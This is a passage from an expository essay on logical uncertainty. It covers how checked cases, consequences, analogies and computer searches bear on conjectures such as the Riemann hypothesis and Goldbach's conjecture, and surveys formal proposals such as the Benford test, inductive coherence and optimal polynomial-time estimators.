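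Corfield separates these possibilities for RH, which in its original form is the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line. He multiplies the probability that 100% of the zeros, taken in their natural order, lie on the line in the long run by the probability that, given this share, there are no exceptions. If the zeros behave independently, a billion successes make the first probability very high. The second, he says, depends on experience with similar functions.

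Suppose a conjecture starts with a 1% chance of being true, a 1% chance of being false with exceptions too rare for checking to find, and a 98% chance of being false in Laplace's way. After 1,000 successful checks, its probability of being true is 48%, compared with 91% if we ignore the possibility of such rare exceptions. Further checking cannot raise the probability above 50%.

### Patterns that held over long ranges

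Pierre de Fermat conjectured that 2^(2^n) + 1 is always prime after finding that it is prime for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The conjecture is false, because the next value, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417. Corfield calls the conjecture a little reckless. The formula supports this judgment, since five successes raise a probability of 1% only to about 6%.

Other patterns held for many more cases before failing. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that at least half of the numbers up to any limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repetitions, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Baker recounts in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* that Pólya checked this up to 1,500 before publishing it. C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958. The smallest limit at which it fails is 906,150,257.

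The Mertens conjecture is similar. It concerns the numbers up to n that are not divisible by any square above 1. Some of these have an even number of prime factors and the rest have an odd number. The conjecture was that, for every n above 1, the two counts differ by less than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, but nobody has found a particular n for which it fails. The bound holds for every n up to 10^16.

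Skewes's problem concerns the claim that the number of primes up to x is always less than li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. The claim holds as far as anyone has counted primes, but J. E. Littlewood proved in the 1910s that it fails somewhere. *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (Paseau 2021) gives an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10^316 for the first failure.

Littlewood's work also explains why the numerical evidence was so misleading. On average, li(x) is too large by about √x/log x. Littlewood proved that swings must sometimes reverse this, but they outgrow the average excess only by a factor of about log log log x, which is still less than 2 at 10^316. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, makes the general point that the reasons a conjecture is false may also show why the evidence for it was so good.

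A reasoner can allow for conjectures that first fail at large numbers by spreading probability over the number of digits in the first counterexample. Suppose that, if a conjecture is false, its first counterexample has more than d digits with probability 1/(d + 1). Checking all numbers of up to d digits without finding a counterexample then multiplies the odds that the conjecture is true by d + 1. If the conjecture starts with a probability of 1%, checking up to three digits raises it only to about 4%, and checking up to 18 digits raises it to about 16%. No theorem supports this choice, but it fits the three failures above much better than Laplace's does. Their first counterexamples have nine digits, at least 17 digits and at most 317 digits, respectively.

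The record for RH illustrates this choice. Franklin's table lists 15 zeros checked by 1903, 1,041 by the 1930s, 25,000 by 1956, 1.5 billion by 1986 and 10^13 by 2004. In 2020 David Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed RH more rigorously up to a height of 3 × 10^12 on the line, and Gowers still gave this as the limit in 2023. Franklin lists 3 × 10^12 as the number of zeros, but it is the height, and about 12 trillion zeros lie below it.

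If we spread our doubt over the number of digits in the position of the first bad zero, the 15 zeros checked by 1903 double the odds on RH, and the 12 trillion checked by now multiply them by 14. More than a century of computing has therefore improved the odds only sevenfold. Corfield likewise expects that another 100 million zeros of the usual kind would hardly change anyone's mind.

Zeros of the zeta function can be stronger evidence for the Riemann hypothesis when they come from regions where a counterexample is more likely. Gowers reports an argument by Enrico Bombieri that a counterexample is most likely near unusually high peaks of the function, which are rare. Odlyzko computed 175 million consecutive zeros around height 10^20, including some in these likelier regions, and all were on the critical line. Bombieri counts this as strong support. Odlyzko is agnostic, because his data suggest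 that the function approaches its long-run behaviour so slowly that even zeros at this height are not representative of those much higher up.

### Whether small numbers are evidence at all

Alan Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, went further and argued that checking cases should not raise confidence in a universal statement about numbers at all. He started from Gottlob Frege's remark that a number's position in the series is not a matter of indifference, as position in space is. Primes and squares, for example, are much more common between 200 and 300 than in a stretch of the same length above 10^10. Baker called a number "minute" if we could write it down in ordinary decimal notation with simple exponents. His argument runs as follows:

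- Every case we can check is a minute number.
- Infinitely many numbers are not minute, and we can never sample any of them.
- Size affects the properties of numbers.
- So every sample is biased, and checked cases carry no weight.

Baker's claim that small cases carry "no weight" is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. If a statement has a prior above 0 and the cases had any chance of failing, their success must raise its probability. Baker would therefore have to say either that universal statements have a prior of 0, or that the small cases were certain to pass even if the statement was false. The first would make a successful proof of such a statement extremely surprising, and the second is wrong for most conjectures, since many false ones fail early. His argument does support the weaker conclusion that the likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

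Some critics reply that scientific samples are biased too, because everything we observe is near us in space and time. Baker answers that we have reason to think small numbers behave differently, but no reason to think nearby objects do. Franklin concedes that bias makes an inference less secure, but argues that it does not make the inference worthless. In his view, the white swans seen in Europe were evidence that all swans are white, even though the generalization was false. He adds that the bias does not weaken a modest conclusion, such as that the next number we calculate will pass.

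The bias matters more for some conjectures than for others. Goldbach's conjecture is true for every even number from 4 up to about 4 × 10^18, and the early cases appear to be the hardest. The number 10 is the sum of two primes in two ways, 100 in 6 ways, 1,000 in 28, 10,000 in 127 and a million in 5,402. For a large number to be a counterexample, this count would have to drop from many thousands to zero. Odd perfect numbers are the opposite case. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and mathematicians know of no odd one. Paseau points out that the smallest odd perfect number, if there is one, must be above 10^1,500, so searches among smaller numbers would fail whether or not one exists.

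Franklin reports a calculation in which the first 100 million digits of pi were 1.86 × 10^30 times more likely if all ten digits are equally common in the long run than if they are not. This ratio depends on the prior chosen over the possible unequal frequencies, and the calculation does not test for a bias that begins only later. Gowers finds such a bias very hard to imagine after 62.8 trillion digits without one. Mathematicians know of patterns that hold for a long time and then stop, as in Skewes's problem, but a late bias in pi would be a pattern that starts only after a very long time.

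Baker has since changed his mind. One problem was that his class of minute numbers was too large. He had only one candidate for a pattern that holds for all minute numbers and then fails. It came from Skewes's problem, and in 2010 a better bound put the failure just above 10^316, which still counts as minute. He still thinks samples of small numbers are biased, but he now argues that the bias strengthens the evidence. Special properties and boundary cases are more common among small numbers, so these numbers are usually the hardest test of a general claim about numbers.

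This seems right for Goldbach's conjecture and wrong for Skewes's problem, where the small cases were the easy ones. For each conjecture, a reasoner needs to estimate where a failure would appear if there were one.

### Using Bayes' rule without omniscience

A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms cannot update on any of this, because it already gives every checked case probability 1. Corfield therefore drops logical omniscience and keeps Bayes' rule. His answer to the objection that better-informed people could then win money from the reasoner is much the same as Hacking's. He adds that someone who could settle a bet by pressing a button but does not is at fault only for failing to seek easily available information, and that the same fault is just as possible in a bet on the colour of one's own socks.

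He also argues that anyone who uses Bayes' rule in science needs it in mathematics. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, derived a mathematical formula from physical assumptions that nobody has made rigorous. The formula is correct in every case mathematicians have been able to check, and this gives physicists more confidence in the assumptions. If a theory of scientific evidence gave every mathematical truth probability 1, that success could not count as evidence under the theory.

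Franklin tries to keep more of the logical ideal by holding that evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree, as a matter of logic, even if nobody can calculate it. To explain how this degree can be below 1 when the conclusion is provable, he imagines people who measured many triangles before anyone had developed geometry. Their measurements gave them good reason to believe that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. A later proof established the same conclusion without making their reasoning wrong.

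The example is persuasive, but P(conclusion given evidence) cannot be a single number, because the proof makes it 1 and the measurements make it less than 1. The probability has to depend on the arguments a reasoner has considered as well as on its evidence. This brings Franklin closer to Corfield than his talk of strict logic suggests.

They also differ over how much of an update logic determines. Pólya, whom Corfield follows, thought that the direction of a change in confidence is the same for everyone but its size depends on the person's background. Bombieri and Odlyzko have the same data about zeros and draw different conclusions. On Franklin's view, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, but he offers no method for telling which.

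### Consequences, analogies and fallen rivals

Pólya described several patterns of plausible reasoning in mathematics, and the most basic is the verified consequence. If a conjecture implies a second statement and the second statement turns out to be true, the conjecture becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule,

new probability = old probability / probability of the consequence beforehand.

Confirming a consequence of a conjecture therefore raises confidence in the conjecture most when the consequence was surprising. This answers Garrabrant and colleagues' question about how much Ramaré's theorem should raise confidence in Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who had given the conjecture 90% and the theorem 95% would raise the conjecture to 94.7% on learning that the theorem was proved, but only to 90.1% if they had already given the theorem 99.9%.

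The prime number theorem follows from the Riemann hypothesis (RH), and mathematicians proved it without RH in 1896. Franklin considers this only moderate support for RH, because RH implies much more. Gowers mentions the number theorist Peter Sarnak's stronger version of the argument. Mathematicians have derived many other consequences from RH and later proved a good number of them by other methods, and none has turned out to be false.

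Research can also test a conjecture when no one intends it to. Most computer scientists believe that P is not equal to NP, which means that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. They have found fast methods for thousands of problems, and have shown for thousands of others that a fast method would make P equal to NP. A single problem on both lists would refute the belief, and Gowers quotes Aaronson's view that the lack of one is the strongest argument for it. For 3-SAT, a known fast method satisfies about 7/8 of the conditions, and Johan Håstad proved that a fast method for any larger fraction would make P equal to NP. But if the fast method for an NP-complete problem such as 3-SAT were extremely complicated, people might have missed it, so the thousands of cases in which the lists almost overlapped are weaker evidence than thousands of independent tests would be.

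A reasoner can easily overestimate how surprising a consequence was. Pólya considered Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, corners − edges + faces = 2. An icosahedron has 12 corners, 30 edges and 20 faces, which fits the formula. Pólya calculated that about 1 in 60 triples of numbers from 1 to 30 would fit, and concluded that the icosahedron made the formula about 60 times more probable.

Corfield identifies two mistakes. The 60 is a likelihood ratio, so it multiplies the odds, not the probability. It is also too large, because it ignores easily derived limits on the numbers of corners and faces. Each edge has two ends and at least three edges meet at each corner, so a solid with 30 edges has at most 20 corners, and for a similar reason at most 20 faces. If each number could be anything from 4 to 20, 9 of the 289 possible pairs would fit the formula, or about 1 in 32. The likelihood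 ratio against a rival hypothesis that includes these limits is therefore about 32, roughly half of 60.

A few checked cases can be stronger evidence than billions of others. One function from nineteenth-century mathematics has an expansion with the coefficients 196,884 and 21,493,760. The monster group, an enormous collection of symmetries that mathematicians studied a century later, has basic representations of dimensions 1, 196,883 and 21,296,876. The first coefficient is 196,883 + 1, and the second is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1. Using each dimension at most twice gives only 27 sums, which lie between 0 and about 43 million, so a number drawn at random from that range would match one of them about once in 1.6 million draws. Further coefficients also fit the pattern, and Richard Borcherds eventually proved that the function and the group are connected. A billion more successes for Goldbach's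 conjecture would be much weaker evidence, because they would be likely even if the conjecture were false.

According to Corfield, an audience of non-mathematicians found these coincidences unconvincing, because the sums use some dimensions more than once. Mathematicians know that representations normally combine this way. So the likelihood ratio depends on background knowledge even when everyone sees the same numbers.

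Proving part of a conjecture can also make the checked cases more valuable. The weak form of Goldbach's conjecture says that every odd number from 7 onwards is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved this in the 1930s for all sufficiently large odd numbers, so only finitely many exceptions were possible. One of the first explicit limits on their size, 3^(3^15), has 6.8 million digits, so checking every odd number up to it was hopeless. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof covered every odd number above 10^27, and a computer check covered the rest, so the checked cases became part of the proof rather than just a sample.

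In Pólya's second pattern, analogy, a conjecture becomes more probable when a similar one turns out to be true. He explained the resemblance as a hope that both follow from some common ground. Suppose the probability that this common ground exists is 50%. If it exists, both conjectures are true, and if it doesn't, each independently has a 20% chance of being true. Each conjecture then starts with a probability of 60%. A proof of one raises the probability of the common ground to 83% and that of the other conjecture to 87%.

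Leonhard Euler used an analogy to find the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors of the form 1 − x/r, one for each root r. Euler treated (sin x)/x, which has the roots ±π, ±2π and so on, as if it were such a polynomial:

(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)….

Euler factored (sin x)/x by its roots, as if it were a polynomial, and got (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…. The function also equals 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …, and comparing the terms in x² gives π²/6 for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. Euler then calculated the sum to several decimal places and found agreement. The analogy with polynomials could have failed, but if it had given a wrong value, the chance of six decimals matching would have been about one in a million.

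RH has an analogue for certain curves, which André Weil proved in 1940. The mathematician Christopher Deninger says this is certainly the best reason to believe RH. Franklin notes that not all experts find the analogy so close, and Gowers mentions other analogues that are false, though he thinks they are too distantly related to matter much. In the numerical example, a looser analogy would lower the probability of the common ground, so proving one conjecture would raise the probability of the other by less.

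In a third pattern, a conjecture becomes more probable when a rival is disproved. If A and B cannot both be true and B turns out to be false, the probability of A becomes P(A)/(1 − P(B)). The Ramsey number R(k, k) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party has either k people who all know each other or k who are all strangers. Gowers expects it to grow roughly like C^k, with √2, 2 and 4 as plausible values of C. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe proved that C, if it exists, is less than 4. Someone who had given 20% to the value 4 and 40% to the value 2 should then have raised the probability of 2 to 50%. This assumes that they learned nothing else from the proof. If its method led them to expect further reductions in the upper bound, they should have raised the probability of √2 by more than the formula gives.

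### Several lines of evidence

The Riemann hypothesis has support from computed zeros, proved consequences and analogy. If two lines of evidence each multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by 10, together they multiply them by 100, provided they are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. If the second line only repeats the first, the combined factor is still 10.

Two facts that each raise the probability of a claim can lower it when combined. A whole number drawn at random from 2 to 9 has a probability of 1/2 of being prime. If it divides 6, it is 2, 3 or 6, and the probability rises to 2/3. The probability also rises to 2/3 if the number is 5, 6 or 7. If both facts hold, the number is 6, which is not prime.

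In *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science*, Wolpert and Kinney try to say when a mathematician should give more weight to a claim that has several lines of evidence. They model a mathematician as a random process that produces questions and answers. A second process serves as an oracle, which one can think of as the whole mathematical community in the infinitely distant future. They call the mathematician calibrated if its predicted probabilities for the oracle's answers are close to the actual probabilities. Calibration in this sense is different from matching the frequency of true statements.

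They define a line of evidence as a set of claims that raises the mathematician's probability for an answer. They also require each further line to raise the probability again when added to the earlier ones, which excludes cases like the number 6. They prove that if the mathematician is calibrated closely enough for all the questions and claims involved, each added line also makes the oracle more likely to give that answer.

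The theorem is correct, but it assumes most of what one would want to know. It assumes that the lines of evidence reinforce each other for a single mathematician, although an appendix derives this from another assumption. Calibration then extends the result to the oracle. Nobody can check whether a mathematician is calibrated with a community in the infinitely distant future, so the theorem does not help to decide whether two lines of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis are separate.

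Their second result concerns inference from an explanation and is close to Pólya's first pattern. If learning one answer makes another α times more probable, then learning the second makes the first α times more probable. When a conjecture implies a consequence, α is 1 divided by the consequence's probability, so the update is the same as before.

### When a computer did the checking

A computer checked the 12 trillion zeros, so people observe only its output, which is physical evidence about a mathematical fact. Corfield quotes a remark attributed to Oscar Lanford that to justify a computer calculation in a proof, one must understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works, as well as prove the program correct.

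Suppose a program prints 7 for a distant digit of pi. Assume it is wrong once in 1,000 times, and that each of the nine wrong digits is then equally likely. It prints 7 with probability 0.999 if the digit is 7 and 0.001/9 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 8,991. The odds that the digit is 7 were 1 to 9 before the run. They are now 999 to 1, which raises the probability from 10% to 99.9%.

If a second program with the same error rate agrees, and its errors are independent, the odds rise to about 9 million to 1. But if there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that both programs share a flaw that makes them print the same wrong digit, the odds are only about 100,000 to 1, and running the two programs again would not improve them. Corfield points out that how much a second program raises the odds depends on how similar the two methods are.

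A program's errors matter more when its output is surprising. Suppose the chance that a new range of even numbers contains a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is one in a million, and a program reports a false counterexample once in 1,000 runs. If the program reports a counterexample, the probability that it is real is only about 0.1%. If a second, equally reliable program independently confirms the report, the probability rises to 50%, and a third confirmation raises it to 99.9%.

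Errors also limit how much evidence a search provides when it finds no counterexample. If a program has a 1% chance of missing a counterexample in its range, finding none multiplies the odds against such a counterexample by at most 100, no matter how many cases the range contains. Extending the range doesn't reduce this 1% chance, so running a second, different program may be a better use of the computing time.

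These rates are only illustrations, but hardware errors do occur. In 1994 Thomas Nicely was adding the reciprocals of twin primes when he found that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided incorrectly. Intel estimated that this happened about once in nine billion random divisions. At that rate, a trillion such divisions would produce about 110 errors.

A reasoner can treat human proofs the same way. Corfield quotes David Hume's observation that a mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he runs over it, and still more when his friends approve of it. Mathematicians have a proof thousands of pages long that every finite simple group, a building block of symmetry, belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the work, admitted that the proof gave him less confidence in the result than did the failure of anyone to find a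 finite simple group outside this list.

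## Learning how often statements of a kind are true

A reasoner can use the statements it has already settled to estimate the probability that a new one is true. If someone wants a quick answer, and a quarter of the similar statements it has settled turned out to be true, it can answer 25%. This leaves open which statements count as similar, and what to do when different sets of similar statements have different frequencies of truth.

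### Predicting truth values as a sequence

The reasoner can leave these choices to a general method for predicting sequences. We number the sentences of arithmetic and write a 1 in place N if PA proves sentence N and a 0 if PA refutes it. The reasoner fills in places as it finds proofs, and the method gives probabilities for the blanks.

The most general predictor of this kind is the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It is a weighted mixture of all programs that print bits, in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Programs whose output doesn't match the known bits are excluded, and the weights of the remaining programs determine the probabilities of the unknown bits. No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly.

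cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, a LessWrong post, proposed feeding this prior the results of a search through PA's proofs in order of length. The post claimed that the prior would learn every computable regularity among the sentences, long before the search reached the proofs in question. A commenter asked for a source. The commenter knew of a proof that a version of the method learns regular subsequences, such as a 1 in every second place, but of none that covers relations between two bits that are both still unknown.

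cousin_it had assumed that if a prior gives a hypothesis a positive probability and all the data fit it, its probability must rise to 1. This is false. Suppose a prior gives equal weight to two theories. In the first, every even place is 0 and the odd places are coin tosses. In the second, every odd place is 0 and the even places are coin tosses. If the actual sequence is all zeros, each zero in an odd place halves the odds of the first theory, and each zero in an even place doubles them again. The probability that all even places are 0 therefore swings between 1/3 and 1/2 forever, although every bit fits it.

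However, this prior gives the actual sequence a probability of 0. The universal prior would avoid this problem, because a short program prints all zeros. But no program prints the truth values of all arithmetical sentences, so a similar problem could arise.

In the discussion under the post, Scott Garrabrant gave an example. Suppose every even place is a 1, the odd places follow no computable rule, and we add a hypothesis to the mixture that predicts every odd place correctly. Each odd place doubles its weight relative to programs that assign 50% there. After four odd places, it can give the next even place a 90% chance of being 0, lose a factor of ten in weight, and then regain that weight on later odd places. The mixture would keep making bad predictions about an obvious pattern. The example needs an uncomputable hypothesis, so it does not prove that the universal prior fails. But it does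 show that Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee success, which would also depend on which hypotheses are in the mixture.

### What running time costs

Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that a short program could search all PA proofs up to length 10^100, print the answers it finds, and toss a coin for every other sentence. The reasoner only feeds in facts with much shorter proofs, so this program would get them all right, and it and its close variants would end up with nearly all the weight. For the 10^100th digit of pi, the program would probably find no proof and toss a coin, so the reasoner would be back at 50% after a computation that nobody could carry out.

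In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) objects on similar grounds that the universal prior is uncomputable and so cannot be the right balance between accuracy and computation. cousin_it suggested replacing the universal prior with the speed prior, which penalizes a program for its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time then adds as much to the penalty as one extra bit of length. Charlie Steiner replied that a penalty for time alone would favour a table of the known answers, which is fast but cannot answer new questions.

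A rough calculation suggests how the combined penalty could favour frequencies. Suppose the reasoner has settled 1,000 statements of some kind and 100 were true. A plain table of the answers takes 1,000 bits. A short, fast program that gives every statement a 10% chance of being true is instead penalised log₂(1/p) bits for each answer, where p is the probability it gave to that answer. This is 0.15 bits for each false statement and 3.3 for each true one, or about 469 bits in total. Searching all proofs of up to L bits takes about 2^L steps, which adds L bits to the penalty, so the frequency program also has a lower penalty than proof search once the proofs are longer than about 469 bits. This is only one favourable case, and nobody in the discussion proved that the speed prior learns frequencies in general.

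### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a precise standard for learning frequencies. By Benford's law, the leading digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for a leading 1.

Mathematicians have proved Benford's law for the powers of 3. A power 3^k starts with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Six of the first 20 powers of 3 start with a 1.

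The test uses powers of 3 that grow much faster. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The nth statement in the test is that the number with n arrows starts with a 1. The first two statements are false, and Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know whether the third is true.

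A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these statements converge to log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Its time limit may be enormous, but the numbers eventually become too large to compute within it. 30.1% is the best answer if the numbers follow Benford's law and no fast program can pick out some of them that start with a 1 more or less often. Neither assumption has been proved.

A program could pass by always answering 0.30103, so Garrabrant and colleagues generalized the test. They consider an infinite set S of statements that ZFC can prove or refute and that a program can recognize within the time limit. Now let W be any program that quickly picks out some members of S. Let K(W) be its length in bits, and r the fraction of provable statements among the first m it picks. They call S an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and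 every m of at least 3 for which W picks that many,

|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

If c is 1 and W has ten bits, r must be within 1.6 percentage points of p after a million picks. After 100 picks the bound is above 1, so it excludes nothing. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will pick an unusual subset by chance. If independent tosses of a biased coin decided which statements were provable, the set would almost surely meet this condition.

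Whether a pattern is irreducible also depends on the time limit. If W has time to compute the nth digit of pi, the statements "the nth digit of pi is a 7" are not an irreducible pattern, because W could pick out only the true ones.

To pass the generalized test, a program must converge to p on every irreducible pattern, without anyone telling it which patterns exist. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that does this. To find a probability for statement N, it proceeds as follows:

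1. It tries each candidate probability P from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N.
2. For each P, it goes through every program Y of fewer than log N bits that accepts N within the time limit. The statements that Y accepts are a possible counterargument to P.
3. For each Y, it tries every such program X as a reference class. It goes in order through the statements that both X and Y accept and looks for a proof or refutation in ZFC, stopping at the first one it cannot settle in time. Q is the number of statements settled and F is the fraction of them that are provable.
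4. It gives X the penalty K(X) or |F − P|√Q / (K(Y)√(log log Q)), whichever is larger.
5. It keeps the smallest penalty over all X for each Y, and then the largest of these over all Y for each P. It returns the P with the smallest result.

The algorithm therefore looks for a simple reference class that contains N and whose frequency stays about the same in the subsets that other simple programs pick out. Stopping at the first unsettled statement prevents a bias towards easy cases. For example, running a program can prove that it halts, but often nothing proves that it doesn't, so a record that skipped the unsettled cases would make halting look too common.

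Suppose the right reference class takes 20 bits to describe and has a frequency of 30%, and that Y has five bits. With 10,000 settled statements, the second term in the penalty for P = 50% is about 2.7, so the penalty is 20, no higher than for 30%. With a million settled statements, the second term is about 25, so the penalty for 50% is higher than for 30%.

The proof that this works in the limit has two parts. Let Z be a program that recognizes S. First, if P is near p, using Z as the reference class keeps the penalty below a fixed constant C for every Y. Second, if P is further from p, let Y be Z. Only finitely many programs X are short enough to have a penalty below C. For each of these that keeps accepting members of S, the frequency approaches p while Q grows, so the penalty for P eventually exceeds C.

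This guarantee is very far from practical. The running time is about N⁴ times the time limit, and more importantly, the algorithm has to wait for answers, which are known for only the first two statements in the Benford sequence. A person would answer 30.1% based on the ordinary powers of 3, but adding those to S would make it reducible, since a fast program can compute their leading digits. So the theorem does not cover the most natural reference class for the Benford sequence.

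### Answers that arrive late

Delayed answers also make it harder to tell which forecasters are predicting well. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) show that even the average penalty can be misleading. They imagine a series of coin tosses in which forecasters predict the first toss once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on. The forecasters see the result of each toss only after making all their predictions about it.

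The best forecast is always 50%, which has a squared penalty of 1/4 each time, or about 28 in total over the 111 predictions for the first three coins. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has a total penalty of at most 11 if the third coin lands heads. The gambler falls far behind after a tail and moves far ahead again after the next head, so comparing their totals never establishes which forecaster is better. Something similar could happen in mathematics. If a thousand open statements are all equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a forecaster who calls them all true is making a single bet.

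Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the answer to the previous one has arrived, so each coin in the example counts about once. They prove that if some forecaster in the collection is optimal on a subsequence, EvOp's penalty on that subsequence converges to that forecaster's. The result gives no guarantee when the best available forecaster is good but not optimal, and the bounds on convergence time are very weak.

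### Respecting logical relations before proving them

None of this makes the probabilities of related statements fit together. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, took up that problem separately. A method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit may still give a theorem any probability at all until it finds the proof. They therefore impose conditions on whole sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, with the nth sentence ready in time polynomial in n. An inductively coherent method revises its probabilities in stages, and meets three conditions:

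- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a sequence implies the next, the probability that stage n gives to the nth sentence converges.
- If exactly one of the nth sentences in three sequences is true for every n, the probabilities that stage n gives to them add up to nearly 1 for large n.

It follows that if a fast program lists only theorems, the probability the method assigns to the nth theorem at stage n tends to 1, even if the proofs grow so quickly that the method could not have found them by then. The probabilities also become coherent in the limit. However, reaching stage n may take exponential time or longer, so learning a pattern at an early stage can still require a lot of computation.

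The algorithm is a variant of Demski's machine. It draws random programs, each of which prints a list of sentences. Its limited search for contradictions also rejects a set of sentences if adding some sentence to the set leads to a short contradiction and adding its negation does too.

An inductively coherent method will learn that the probabilities of the ten possible values for the 10^n-th digit of pi add up to 1. But it could assign 60% to 7 and divide the other 40% among the remaining nine values. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reason to expect the method to learn to assign each value a probability of one in ten.

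MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced the work on inductive coherence, first called uniform coherence, and the work on delayed answers. It described learning logical relations and learning frequencies as problems that MIRI could solve separately but found difficult to solve together. The methods for one did not seem to help with the other.

The reason probably lies in how the algorithms assign probabilities. The Benford algorithm chooses a reference class for each sentence separately, so "A", "B" and "A or B" can get their probabilities from different classes, and nothing makes the three probabilities consistent. In the modified version of Demski's machine, a program can print a single claim about an uncomputed digit. Since that claim makes no prediction about the digits already computed, their frequencies cannot count against it. The claim's probability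 then depends largely on the length of the programs that print it. Later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues achieved both properties in *Logical Induction*, with a method that takes its probabilities from the prices in a market where programs bet on theorems.

### Estimates as approximate answers to a class of questions

MacFie argues that it makes no sense to look for the best probability a limited reasoner could compute for a single question, because the best output is the truth, and some trivial program prints it. We can only compare methods over many questions, and we need to know how often each question comes up. If an adversary picks the question, the safest method answers 1/2 to every question it can't solve exactly.

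MacFie cites a result that, unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time method of setting odds on satisfiability problems, which include 3-SAT, infinitely often loses more than some fixed amount to an adversarial polynomial-time bettor.

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) develops the case in which questions come from a known distribution. The motivating example is a bet, at odds of 10 to 1, that the licence plate number 7614829 is prime. Reasoning like the pupil's about 221 gives a probability of about 22%. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 1 in 11, so it looks good. But the number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses.

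For each size k, there is a distribution over questions. A polynomial-time method P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time method Q,

average of (P − truth)² ≤ average of (Q − truth)² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks quickly as k grows. Kosoy proves that optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Under certain conditions they are calibrated, they add up for questions that exclude each other, and a form of conditional probability works. Any two optimal estimators for the same questions also nearly agree on average.

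An optimal estimator exists whenever a program can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers. For example, the program could multiply two or three random primes, and the question would be whether the product has two prime factors or three. The answer is available because the program started from the primes, even if nobody else can factor the product. Kosoy's estimator generates a sample of such questions, runs every program up to a certain length on all of them for a limited time, and uses the program with the smallest total squared error. The generated questions must resemble those the estimator will be given later.

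When a question's answer depends only on k, as in "Is digit number 10^k of pi a 7?", a program with one stored bit could answer it correctly for any given k. An optimal estimator would therefore have to be nearly perfect on such questions. If no fast method computes these digits of pi, no optimal estimator exists for this question in Kosoy's basic setting, so 10% is not optimal either. Drawing the digit's position at random from a large range avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the range.

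The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that a paper from around 2100 would show, in a precise sense, that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999. MacFie similarly points out that this number would be partly subjective, because it would depend on which class of problems the authors had placed the conjecture in.

### When no case has been positive

A record of yes and no answers can also leave out the most relevant information. The LessWrong post *sphere packing and logical uncertainty* gives the example of packing equal spheres as densely as possible in 24-dimensional space. Henry Cohn and Abhinav Kumar proved that no arrangement could be more than about 10^−28 percent denser than the best one known, the Leech lattice. With so little room for improvement, it seemed clear that the Leech lattice was the best, and in 2016 mathematicians proved that it is.

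A commenter said many approaches to logical uncertainty cannot reason this way. The probability should depend on whether the room for something to happen is 0.001 or 10^−30, even if it has never happened. But Laplace's rule uses only the record of past answers, so it gives the same probability in both cases. The commenter said telling the method which class of objects to compare and which number to measure would help, but called this cheating because finding the class is much of the problem.

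Another reader replied that the tiny number means little by itself, because volumes in high dimensions are often tiny. For example, a sphere of radius 1 in 24 dimensions has a volume of about 0.002. Small volumes alone do not explain Cohn and Kumar's limit, because it is a ratio of two densities, but the reader is right that we need something to compare the number with.

Suppose the Leech lattice were not the densest packing, and the possible improvement were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1%. The chance of it being below 10^−28 percent would then be 10^−28, so Cohn and Kumar's result would be overwhelming evidence for the lattice. If we instead spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 down to 10^−100, the chance would be 70%, and the result would be only weak evidence. Data on the size of improvements in other packing problems could help us choose between these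 assumptions, but a record of which packings were optimal would not.

### Twenty-two million settled implications

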